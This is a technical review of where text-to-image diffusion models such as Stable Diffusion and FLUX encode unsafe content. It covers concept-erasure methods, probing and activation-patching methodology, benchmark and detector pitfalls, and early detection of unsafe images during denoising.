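# Where and when image diffusion models encode unsafe content, and whether interventions can rely on it

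## How image diffusion models work and how unsafe output is counted

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image all work this way. Developers train these models on pictures and captions from the web. The early Stable Diffusion models learned from more than 2.3 billion such pairs from LAION, a public dataset whose compilers had labelled potentially inappropriate pictures but left them in. The models learned from those pictures too, and they sometimes produce similar ones when the prompt doesn't ask for them. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion prompts made of a nationality and the word "body", for 50 countries. A detector found explicit nudity in about 35% of the images on average, and in over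 75% of those for Japan.

Developers can filter the finished pictures, but anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can switch the filter off. Many researchers therefore work on concept erasure, which changes the model's weights or computation so that it no longer produces the concept. It would help them to know which layers encode the unsafe content, and at what point between the noise and the finished picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detect-and-Guide*, complained that most existing methods leave it unclear which intermediate variables are responsible. Researchers study this question with probes, activation patching, attention analysis and other tools, and nearly all of them score the result by counting unsafe pictures.

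### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion performs diffusion entirely on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. An encoder converts a 512 × 512 image into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, and a decoder turns such a grid back into pixels.

A training example starts from the latent $z_0$ of a real picture, mixed with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

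The number $\alpha_t$ sets the mixture. Near 1 the latent is almost clean, and near 0 it is almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the noise level $t$ and an encoding $c$ of the caption, and it has to guess the noise. Training minimises the squared error of the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

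Generation reverses this process. The sampler starts with pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes some of it. It takes many small steps because removing all the noise at once would be, as Schramowski and colleagues put it, an extremely hard problem. The decoder then turns the final latent into an image.

Because the network estimates the noise, it also gives an estimate of the finished picture at every step. Solving the mixing equation for $z_0$, with the network's guess in place of the true noise, yields the predicted clean latent:

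$$\hat z_0^{(t)} = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Anyone can decode this halfway through a run and look at it. Early on it is a blur, and the formula shows why: an error in the noise estimate reaches $\hat z_0$ multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$. At $\alpha_t = 0.01$ that factor is about 10, at $\alpha_t = 0.99$ about 0.1. The common DDIM sampler, which Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, use on Stable Diffusion 1.4, builds each next latent from this prediction. It takes $\hat z_0$ and mixes noise back in at the next, slightly lower level. In its deterministic form:

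$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0^{(t)} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

FLUX and other recent models use a variant called rectified flow. It mixes the clean latent and the noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the difference $v = \epsilon - z_0$. The predicted clean latent is then $\hat z_0 = z_t - t\,v$, so a researcher can still get a provisional picture at any step.

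A model run this way follows its prompt only loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's pull. During training the developers drop the caption from a fixed share of examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At generation time it does both at each step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right)$$

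When the guidance scale $s_g$ is 1, the guided estimate $\tilde\epsilon$ equals the prediction made with the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 normally uses a scale of 7.5, which amplifies the prompt's contribution, including any unsafe content, several times. The guided estimate then replaces $\epsilon_\theta$ in the update.

Papers number the steps differently, so below, step 1 always means the noisiest step. Many papers count down from $T$, which makes their $t$ step $T - t + 1$ here. In a 50-step run, their $t = 50$ is step 1 and their $t = 1$ is step 50. Others count up from 0, starting at the noisiest step. Runs also vary in length. Kumar and colleagues use 50 steps for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) uses 28 for FLUX.1-dev and only 4 for FLUX.1-schnell, a distilled version of the same model. The first step is 2% of a 50-step run but 25% of a 4-step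 run, so a finding about step 1 of 4 may not hold for step 1 of 50.

### Inside the denoiser

In Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and XL, the denoising network is a U-Net. Its down blocks shrink the grid of features, a middle block processes the smallest grid, and the up blocks enlarge it again. Shortcuts carry features from each down block to the up block of the same size. In version 1.4, the grid shrinks from 64 cells on a side to 32, then 16, then 8 in the middle block.

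Most blocks contain convolutions, which mix neighbouring cells, and a small transformer with three kinds of layer. Self-attention lets every image position draw on every other. Cross-attention brings in the prompt. A feed-forward layer then transforms each position on its own, and its hidden units are what people usually mean by "neurons" in these models. The cross-attention layer computes

$$Q = hW_Q,\quad K = cW_K,\quad V = cW_V,\qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

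where $h$ holds the image features, $c$ the encoded prompt and $d$ the width of the attention head. (Each attention layer has several heads, which run this computation in parallel with their own weights.) The softmax gives a table with one row per image position and one column per prompt token, and each row sums to 1. Laid out on the grid, the column for "nude" becomes a heat map of where that word acts. Such maps need care: Li and colleagues found that the one for "nude person" also lit up a cat.

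In these U-Nets, the prompt enters through cross-attention, and its encoding $c$ stays the same at every step. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are an obvious place to change how a word affects the image, and many erasure methods for Stable Diffusion edit them.

Diffusion transformers (DiTs) replace the U-Net with a stack of transformer blocks of equal size. They cut the latent into patches, treat each patch as a token, and pass the whole sequence through the stack. FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion parameters, is the usual test case. It has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. Each of these 57 blocks has 24 attention heads, so there are 1,368 heads that could encode a concept. At 512 × 512 pixels, the model processes 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens.

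In a double-stream block the text tokens and the image tokens keep separate weights and separate residual streams (running totals to which each block adds its result). Konovalova and colleagues write the updates as

$$X_{\text{img}}^{\ell+1} = X_{\text{img}}^{\ell} + R_{\text{img}}(X_{\text{img}}^{\ell}, X_{\text{txt}}^{\ell}; e),\qquad X_{\text{txt}}^{\ell+1} = X_{\text{txt}}^{\ell} + R_{\text{txt}}(X_{\text{txt}}^{\ell}, X_{\text{img}}^{\ell}; e)$$

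Both streams appear on the right-hand side of both equations because joint attention combines them. A single-stream block also uses the same weights for both kinds of token. The prompt enters the model a second way, through the extra term $e$. One text encoder, T5, supplies the text tokens, and another, CLIP, supplies a single summary vector. The model combines this vector with the noise level and uses the result to scale and gate the computation in its blocks. If an edit changes only the attention to text tokens, the prompt can still influence the image through $e$.

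Joint attention computes one table over all tokens at once:

$$A = \text{softmax}\begin{bmatrix} M_{\text{txt,txt}} & M_{\text{txt,img}} \\ M_{\text{img,txt}} & M_{\text{img,img}} \end{bmatrix}$$

*What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lower-left part, where image positions draw on text tokens, does the job of the old cross-attention, so researchers can still inspect and edit it. But the text is no longer isolated from the image. Text tokens now draw on image tokens too (upper right), so after the first block the vector for "nude" depends on the half-formed picture and changes from step to step. Each image position's attention weights also sum to one across text and image tokens together, so turning down one word changes how the parts of the picture draw on each other. And the 38 single-stream blocks have no text-only weight matrix to edit. Zhang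 and colleagues conclude that many U-Net techniques cannot transfer effectively to DiTs. That seems right for methods that rewrite cross-attention weights, but less clearly so for methods that only add to or subtract from activations.

### Prompts that elicit unsafe images

The standard test set is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues assembled from prompts that users had written for image generators. It has 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Konovalova and colleagues searched the set with 133 patterns and found explicit references in 1.5% of the prompts; the word "nudity" occurs in one. Because so few prompts are explicit, I2P is a fair test of whether a safeguard handles indirect requests, but most of its prompts produce nothing unsafe on a given try.

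In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared I2P with their own set of 6,432 prompts, which covers 14 subcategories, including explicit pornography, "weapons and conflicts" and "bloody content". Across eight open models, detectors flagged 32% of the images from I2P prompts and 74% of those from the new set. The comparison slightly favors the new set, because the team had discarded any prompt that failed to produce the intended content in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, and both models are among the eight. The other six models also show the gap.

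They generate two images per prompt and count the prompt as risky if at least one is flagged. A model that produces an unsafe image half the time, independently on each try, would score 75% under this rule, compared with 50% with one image per prompt. Under the two-image rule, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 98% on explicit pornography, 85% on weapons and 68% on blood. FLUX scores 96%, 94% and 86% on the same categories.

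Three more prompt sets, Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiff, test whether a safeguard holds against adversarial prompts. Zhang and colleagues use 80 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion and 142 from UnlearnDiff, all aimed at sexual content. They group 931 I2P prompts with these, although the I2P prompts began as ordinary user prompts.

None of these sets grades severity. *InGuard* (2026) notes that the sets' annotations record which risks a prompt carries and how often it elicits them. A picture of a holstered pistol and a picture of a massacre can therefore count equally in the same category.

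### What NudeNet counts as nudity

NudeNet, the detector used for most of the numbers, draws a box around each body part it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Researchers keep only the boxes that score above a threshold. Konovalova et al. and Kumar et al. use 0.6, while Zhang et al. use 0.7, which discards more of the less certain boxes.

The list of parts is broader than the word "nudity" suggests. Besides breasts, genitals, anus and buttocks it includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies, and male breasts count as well as female ones. One bare-chested swimmer can add several detections to the total. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, Kumar and colleagues report 646 detections, of which 342, more than half, are feet, bellies and armpits. Their table also covers a long list of erasure methods. Grouping the body parts for four of them gives this:

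| Detections on I2P (threshold 0.6) | Total | Breasts and genitals | Buttocks | Feet, bellies, armpits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 646 | 260 | 44 | 342 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 28 | 5 | 88 |
| MACE | 109 | 32 | 2 | 75 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

SAeUron beats AdvUnlearn and MACE beats ESD-u on total detections, but both orders reverse when only breasts and genitals are counted. The differences are a handful of detections over 4,703 prompts, which is too small to justify ranking the methods by either count, but papers do rank methods on totals like these.

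Detector counts partly match human judgments. Zhang and colleagues had three people rate images from 100 sexual prompts on a scale from 1 (no sexual content) to 5 (clearly explicit). Plain FLUX.1-dev averaged 3.70, an erasure method called EraseAnything 2.84 and their own method 2.39. NudeNet ranked the three in the same order but made the improvement look larger. Detections fell by 54% under their method, while the average rating fell from fairly explicit to just below the middle of the scale. They describe their figures as detector-based proxies and note that feet and buttocks may not count as sexually explicit in every context.

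### Why counts from different papers do not line up

Papers count unsafe output in different ways. Konovalova and colleagues count boxes, so one image can contribute several. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* defines the risk ratio as the share of prompts that produced a risky image. *What Concepts Lie Within?* uses the same term for the number of risky images after a defence divided by the number before. The unmodified model therefore scores 100%, and a defence that increases the number of risky images scores higher. One reached 135.5% on the MMA-Diffusion prompts. In practice, the paper seems to count boxes rather than images, at least for the 100 sexual prompts, because its breakdown by body part exactly fits a total of 111 detections.

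The ranking of two erasure methods can change with the experimental set-up, as the published results for ESD and EraseAnything on FLUX.1-dev show. Konovalova and colleagues, who took their figures for these methods from EraseAnything's own paper, list 605 detections on I2P for the unmodified model, 506 (84%) after ESD and 199 (33%) after EraseAnything. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods themselves on their 931 I2P prompts and found the reverse ranking, with 52% of detections remaining after ESD and 72% after EraseAnything. The choice of prompts, the threshold and the fine-tuning settings may all have contributed, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which caused the reversal. Comparing results across papers is therefore mostly uninformative unless the whole protocol matches. Comparisons within one paper's table are usually useful, though less so when the baselines were copied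 from elsewhere.

### Violence, weapons and the other detector

For unsafe content other than nudity, papers mostly use Q16, a classifier that labels a whole image as inappropriate or not. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on images that people had confirmed as risky, it caught 89% of the bloody ones, 79% of those with weapons, and 10.5% of the explicit pornography. By contrast, a widely used detector of not-safe-for-work images caught 98% of the pornography and under 3% of the weapons. They reached 92% across all categories with a small vision-language model, but only by specifying, for each prompt, which risky elements to look for. Using this method on another dataset would require new annotation.

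Some papers therefore combine detectors. Konovalova and colleagues count an I2P image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it, so an image can be counted under "violence" because it shows a bare foot. Kumar and colleagues attribute their I2P figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Q16. They report 48.9% inappropriate images overall, 46.3% for violence prompts and 60.2% for sexual prompts. The 60.2% is hard to explain, because Q16 misses nine out of ten explicit images. That figure also covers prompts with other kinds of disturbing content, and it may come from the combined rule.

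Far more studies measure nudity than violence or weapons, so most of what is known about where these models encode unsafe content concerns nudity. Li and colleagues test their method only on sexual content, and Kumar and colleagues train mainly against nudity and use the remaining I2P categories to check generalisation. Developers also seem to prioritise nudity. Zhang and colleagues saw signs that explicit content had been deliberately suppressed in PixArt, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, but no such signs for other categories. Convenience is probably one reason for this focus, since one can draw a box around a body part but often not around violence.

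### Measuring the damage to harmless pictures

A model that produced only grey squares would pass every test described so far, so researchers also generate images from harmless captions, usually from the MS-COCO dataset, and report one or more of three measures. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. LPIPS compares pairs of images from before and after the intervention, and a low value means the image barely changed.

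FID and LPIPS can disagree. In the nudity experiment of Zhang and colleagues on FLUX.1-dev, an editing method called UCE had the best FID, 21.90, but its LPIPS of 0.28 was four times that of the least intrusive methods. UCE seems to have replaced harmless pictures with different harmless pictures, which does not worsen FID. FID also depends on the reference images, which vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues used images from the unmodified model, while Kumar and colleagues used real COCO photographs. Kumar and colleagues argue that some methods achieve a good FID by collapsing diversity or smoothing textures. They had an interest in arguing this, because their own method raised FID from 37.35 to 52.28 while barely changing the CLIP score (0.313 to 0.311).

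## What it means for a layer or step to encode a concept

When researchers write that a layer "encodes" nudity, they may have run any of four experiments, which can give different results for the same layer. They may have found that a classifier can read the concept from the layer's activations, that the layer puts a lot of attention on the word "nude", that changing its activations changes whether the picture contains nudity, or that an edit there removes nudity without affecting other pictures. A safeguard needs the last property, but it takes the most work to test, so researchers often begin with an easier experiment. They can probe, change or edit any site, from a whole layer to a single neuron at one denoising step, but they can measure attention to a word only in attention layers and their heads.

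### Reading the concept with a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the model many times, record the activations $h$ at one site, and label each run by whether it has the concept. The usual probe is linear:

$$\hat y = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the image model unchanged. High accuracy on new runs means a weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups.

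Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, trained probes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to mark which part of the picture belonged to the main object, with a separate probe for each of 16 self-attention layers and 15 steps. They scored the overlap with the true outline from 0 to 1. It reached 0.84 by step 5 and 0.85 at the end. The same probes on a network with random weights managed 0.30 at best, so most of the score came from what the model had learned. (They had thrown out sexual and violent images, so the result concerns objects in general.)

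Random labels are another control, besides random weights. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on a language model to predict each word's part of speech, then to predict a random label assigned to each word, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy was weak evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Ranking layers by selectivity can reverse their order by accuracy. The model's first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). A peak in probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which layer best represents a concept.

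For image models, the prompt is the bigger concern because every cross-attention layer in a U-Net receives the encoded prompt. If all the unsafe prompts contain "nude" and none of the safe ones do, a probe can score well almost anywhere in the network by detecting that word. A prompt-only baseline controls for this by training the same kind of classifier on the text encoder's output. Only the amount by which the probe outperforms this baseline counts as evidence about the image network. *Excess Separability* (2026) similarly requires probes on language models to beat the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of texts.

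The test set also needs prompts that lead to nudity without naming it, and prompts that use the word harmlessly, such as "nude lipstick". A stricter design is to generate many pictures from one prompt, each with different starting noise, and label each picture. A classifier given only the prompt can then do no better than always guess the more common label.

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether later layers use the information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a concept is absent, since the concept may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

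### Attention to the concept's word

Attention weights need no training and no labels. Zhang and colleagues define the sensitivity of head $k$ to the token $t^*$, say "nude", as

$$S_k(t^*) = \frac{1}{|\Omega_k|}\sum_{i\in\Omega_k} A_k[i,t^*]$$

where $A_k[i,t^*]$ is the weight that image position $i$ gives to the token, and $\Omega_k$ contains the 5% of positions with the highest weights. Averaging over the whole picture would dilute a concept that occupies one corner of it. Some heads may attend strongly to any noun, so when their safeguard decides which heads to treat more strictly, it subtracts the average sensitivity to 100 harmless objects.

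The attention weight is the share of a token's value vector that a position takes in. It doesn't measure what the vector contains, and a word's own tokens may contain little. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) replaced all but one of a prompt's encoded tokens with blank padding and generated a picture from the one that remained. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. When they removed all empty tokens like "pe" and "an" in FLUX.1-schnell, 98% of the pictures that had matched their prompts still did.

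Other tokens can also carry the content. In 11% of the word pairs that Kaplan and colleagues tested, one word had picked up content from the other, so "a pool by a table" could produce a pool table. *Padding Tone* (2025) found that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, unlike Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, store information about the picture in the padding tokens during generation and use it later. An attention head in FLUX could therefore pass on nudity while putting almost no weight on "nude". If the prompt never names the concept, there is no obvious column of the attention table to measure.

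High attention does not necessarily mean a large effect. When Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested causal effects directly in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they found that the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net were largely unimportant.

### Changing the activations

The direct test is activation patching, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a recipe for it. The researcher picks two prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a nude man on a beach" and "a clothed man on a beach". They run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the second, overwrite the activations at one site with the saved values, and look at the result. The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find, because a site that handles only the beach has much the same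 activations in both runs, so patching it will show no effect. With a diffusion model, both runs should also start from the same noise, and the researcher has to choose whether to overwrite the site at one step or at all of them.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the effect in a language model as a fraction. With a detector's average score $s$ in place of their probability of the right answer, it becomes

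$$E = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{unpatched}}}{s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means the score fully matched that of the run that supplied the activations. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using all-or-nothing scores, such as a NudeNet count with a threshold of 0.6, when searching for sites. A patch that lowered the detector's confidence from 0.95 to 0.65 would seem to have no effect, while one that lowered it from 0.61 to 0.59 would seem to remove the nudity completely.

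Ablation needs no second prompt, because the researcher overwrites the site with zeros or with its average value. But zeros may be far from anything the later layers met in training, and the picture can then fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) tested models that produce hidden "latent tokens" before answering a question about an image. Replacing those tokens with noise of the same mean and spread made almost no difference. Setting them close to zero made one of the models repeat itself, and its accuracy collapsed. The near-zero test alone would have made the tokens seem important.

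Replacement activations should therefore stay within the model's normal range. In a diffusion model, they should come from the same denoising step, because activations change with the noise level. *Padding Tone* took its replacements from a prompt made entirely of padding, which the encoder had processed in the usual way. Even real activations can be inconsistent with those around them. If the two men on the beach stand in different places by step 30, copying the activations for one man's torso into the other picture may put skin in the sky.

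Ablation also needs a comparison with random sites. Switching off 68 attention heads might spoil the picture so badly that NudeNet no longer finds a body, so the researcher should also switch off 68 random heads, over several draws, and check image quality each time. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues made a similar comparison for features of a language model that judged statements true or false. When they ablated features that a probe relied on and that the model's answer was also sensitive to, 12% of answers flipped on statements not used to select the features. Ablating an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 8.5%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The random features were a weak baseline because ablating them barely changed the model's output. For attention heads, random sets matched on average activity would be a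 fairer comparison.

Researchers can also use a probe to guide changes to the activations. Chen and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe located the main object about 100 pixels from its original position, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The median overlap between the object in the finished picture and the new outline was 0.69, against 0.46 with no intervention. This worked when they edited the first five of 15 steps. Late edits did not effectively move the object, although the probes were most accurate late in the run. Evidently, a probe can read a feature of the image from a late step even though earlier steps have already determined that feature.

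### Necessary sites and sufficient sites

Patching can run in two directions. Copying a site's activations from the clothed run into the nude run tests whether the site is necessary, which it is if the nudity disappears. Copying them from the nude run into the clothed run tests whether the site is sufficient, which it is if nudity appears. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test "noising" and the second "denoising". This use of "denoising" is unrelated to the diffusion model's denoising steps.

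If nudity appears only when sites A and B both carry it, each site is necessary but not sufficient, so testing whether either one is sufficient misses both. If either site is enough on its own, each is sufficient but not necessary, so ablating them one at a time finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this kind of redundancy in language models, where backup heads take over when researchers disable another head. In one case they cite, the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation revealed only about 30% of the disabled head's normal contribution.

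Sufficiency is easy to achieve near the end of the network. Copying the last layer's output from a source run at every step reproduces that run's noise estimates and, from the same starting noise, its exact picture. The last layer is therefore sufficient for nudity, and for everything else in the picture. A positive result means more when the site is small and has few layers before it. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, uses a stricter test, which sets every component to zero except a chosen few and checks whether those few still produce the behaviour. A positive result on this test is strong evidence of sufficiency, but a negative one may only reflect how far the zeros are from the model's normal activations.

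### Removing the concept and little else

Hase and colleagues judge an edited fact in a language model by whether the new answer appears, whether it survives rewording, and whether answers about similar subjects stay the same. By the same criteria, an edit that removes nudity from an image model has to work on both explicit and indirect prompts, and leave images of swimmers, marble statues and medical drawings unchanged. Prompts for these related subjects are a harder test than ordinary MS-COCO captions, because an overly broad edit will probably damage them first.

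*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares its edits with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. The wrong-target comparison would suit image models. If erasing "cat" at a layer reduces nudity as much as erasing "nude" does, the layer is merely fragile. Editability also has to be tested separately, because Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicted where edits would succeed in a language model.

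### An example with invented numbers

A hypothetical model has three layers of interest, A, B and C, and is tested on 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is nude or clothed. Unmodified, the model produces 94 unsafe images from the nude prompts and 4 from the clothed ones. All numbers in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

| Invented results | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C | B and C together |
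|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 95% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Attention on "nude" | 30% | 4% | 3% | – |
| Unsafe pictures from 100 clothed prompts, with activations from the nude run | 4 | 91 | 90 | 93 |
| Unsafe pictures from 100 nude prompts, after ablation | 94 | 94 | 93 | 5 |
| Harmless portraits spoiled by the same ablation, out of 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 45 |

Layer A looks best on attention and has a good probe score, but patching it has no effect in either direction. Its probe detects the prompt's text, which cross-attention has brought into the layer. Layers B and C get the prompt through their own cross-attention rather than from A. The prompt-only baseline shows that the text is enough to explain the probe's score, since the rule "unsafe if the prompt contains *nude*" is right for 94 of the nude prompts and 96 of the clothed ones, matching the probe's 95% accuracy.

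Layers B and C each hold a copy of the concept. Ablating either alone changes almost nothing, while ablating both removes the nudity, so testing layers one at a time would suggest that no layer encodes it. Testing every pair is feasible with three layers, but FLUX's 1,368 heads form 935,028 pairs. Although B and C together cause the nudity, ablating both also spoils 45 of 100 portraits, which makes ablation a poor way to intervene there. A gentler edit to the same layers, such as subtracting a steering direction, might still work.

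### Measuring whether locations are stable

A location found on one prompt is useful only if it holds for others. The simplest measure compares the top-ranked sites from two prompts, using the Jaccard overlap:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The top 5% of 1,368 heads is 68 heads. If the top sets for two prompts share 40 heads, they contain 68 + 68 − 40 = 96 different heads in total, and the overlap is 40/96, about 0.42. Two random sets of 68 would share 68 × 68 / 1,368 heads on average, or about 3.4.

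Overlap above chance is weak evidence that two lists of components match. Tiwari and colleagues compared the 100 features that their probe weighted most with the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The lists shared 12 features, 20 times the 0.61 expected by chance, but the other 88 features in each list were missing from the other. A better baseline is the overlap between unrelated concepts. If "nude" and "bicycle" share 38 of their top 68 heads, then 40 shared heads between two nude prompts are little evidence of anything specific to nudity. Repeating one prompt with different starting noise gives a realistic upper limit on overlap.

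The cut-off at 5% is arbitrary, and Spearman's rank correlation avoids it by comparing the order of all $n$ sites:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between site $i$'s two ranks, and the formula assumes no ties. $\rho$ runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and Tiwari and colleagues got 0.10. When most sites have scores near zero, as Zhang and colleagues found for heads in FLUX, their order is mostly noise. That can pull $\rho$ down even when the ranks of the few important heads match, so both measures are worth reporting.

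For a safeguard, the more useful quantity is the share of an effect that survives transfer. The researcher selects sites on one set of prompts, intervenes on another, and compares the result with sites selected for the second set:

$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{transferred}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is a drop in the rate of unsafe pictures, measured on prompts not used in the selection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a set's own sites lower the rate by 60 percentage points, transferred sites by 36 and random sites by 4. Then $T$ is (36 − 4)/(60 − 4), or 57%. The same ratio works for other kinds of content, and for other models if their sites can be matched.

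Overlap and transfer can give conflicting results. In the invented model, layer B might rank first for one prompt and layer C for another, so the overlap is zero. Copying the nude run's activations into B would still produce nudity for both prompts.

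## How early unsafe content can be detected during denoising

Several teams have built detectors that use a diffusion model's internal state partway through a run to predict whether the finished picture will be unsafe. A service that could detect this at step 5 of 50 could stop there, saving most of the computation and never producing the picture. Reported accuracies often exceed 90%, sometimes at steps where a person looking at the decoded latent would see only noise.

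Such a result could mean that the picture is already bound to be unsafe, or only that the detector, like any probe, is picking up information about the prompt. In the second case, the accuracy at step 5 would not show when the picture takes shape. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing the detector with a prompt-only baseline, running many seeds under one prompt (a seed fixes the starting noise), or changing the prompt during the run.

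### Classifying the predicted noise at step 5

In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called In-Generation Detection on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It takes the U-Net's noise estimate at a single step, flattens the 64 × 64 × 4 grid into a list of 16,384 numbers, and passes it through five fully connected layers that classify the run as unsafe or clean. The training set had 1,400 I2P prompts, 200 from each category, and 1,400 captions from MS-COCO. The test set had 647 new prompts of each kind.

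The table shows results for selected steps. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random unsafe example above a random clean one, so 50% is chance.

| Step (of 50) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 85.0% | 88.2% | 90.3% |
| AUROC | 95.5% | 92.1% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

Yang and colleagues chose step 5 because detection is about as accurate there as at the last step, and stopping there saves the remaining 45 steps. Detection at step 5 would still be an imprecise filter on its own, because a threshold that catches 95% of the I2P prompts also stops 26% of the harmless captions.

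The classifier's accuracy falls by ten points between steps 5 and 15 before it recovers, which is odd because a signal from the forming picture should get stronger as the noise clears. Perhaps the classifier detects the prompt's direct effect on the noise estimate at first and the visible picture later. Yang and colleagues also don't specify the seeds, which matter because if every run began from the same noise, any difference between two noise estimates would come from the prompts.

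A bigger problem is that Yang and colleagues labelled a run unsafe if its prompt came from I2P, whatever the picture showed. Han and Lee (2026) sampled I2P in the same proportions for *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced unsafe pictures for 41% of their 647 test prompts. A detector that judged the pictures perfectly would therefore flag about 41% of the I2P half and almost none of the COCO half, so its accuracy against these labels would be about 70%. It could reach 91% only if about 82% of the I2P pictures were unsafe. Even if Han and Lee's automatic checkers missed many unsafe pictures, much of In-Generation Detection's accuracy seems to come from something other than unsafe content.

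The style of the prompts is one possible explanation. People who write for image generators add artists' names and phrases like "ultra detailed", while COCO captions plainly describe photographs. Style probably isn't the whole explanation, because the detector also scored 89.7% on a test with 500 prompts from the web forum 4chan, which earlier researchers had selected for toxicity and syntactic resemblance to COCO captions. But Detoxify, a classifier that reads only text, scored 99.7% on the same test, so the wording alone could account for the detector's score.

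Yang and colleagues compared their detector with seven text filters, whose accuracy on the main test was between 51% and 59%. Badly placed thresholds may explain most of the gap between the filters and the detector. OpenAI's moderation tool had an accuracy of 57.5% but an AUROC of 88.9%, so it ranked the prompts fairly well but used a poor threshold. A three-layer version of In-Generation Detection had the same problem, with an accuracy of 50.2% and an AUROC of 96.5%. More importantly, none of the filters had trained on the 2,800 prompts used to train the detector. The comparison should have included the same five-layer network trained on the text encoder's output for those prompts, which would probably do very well.

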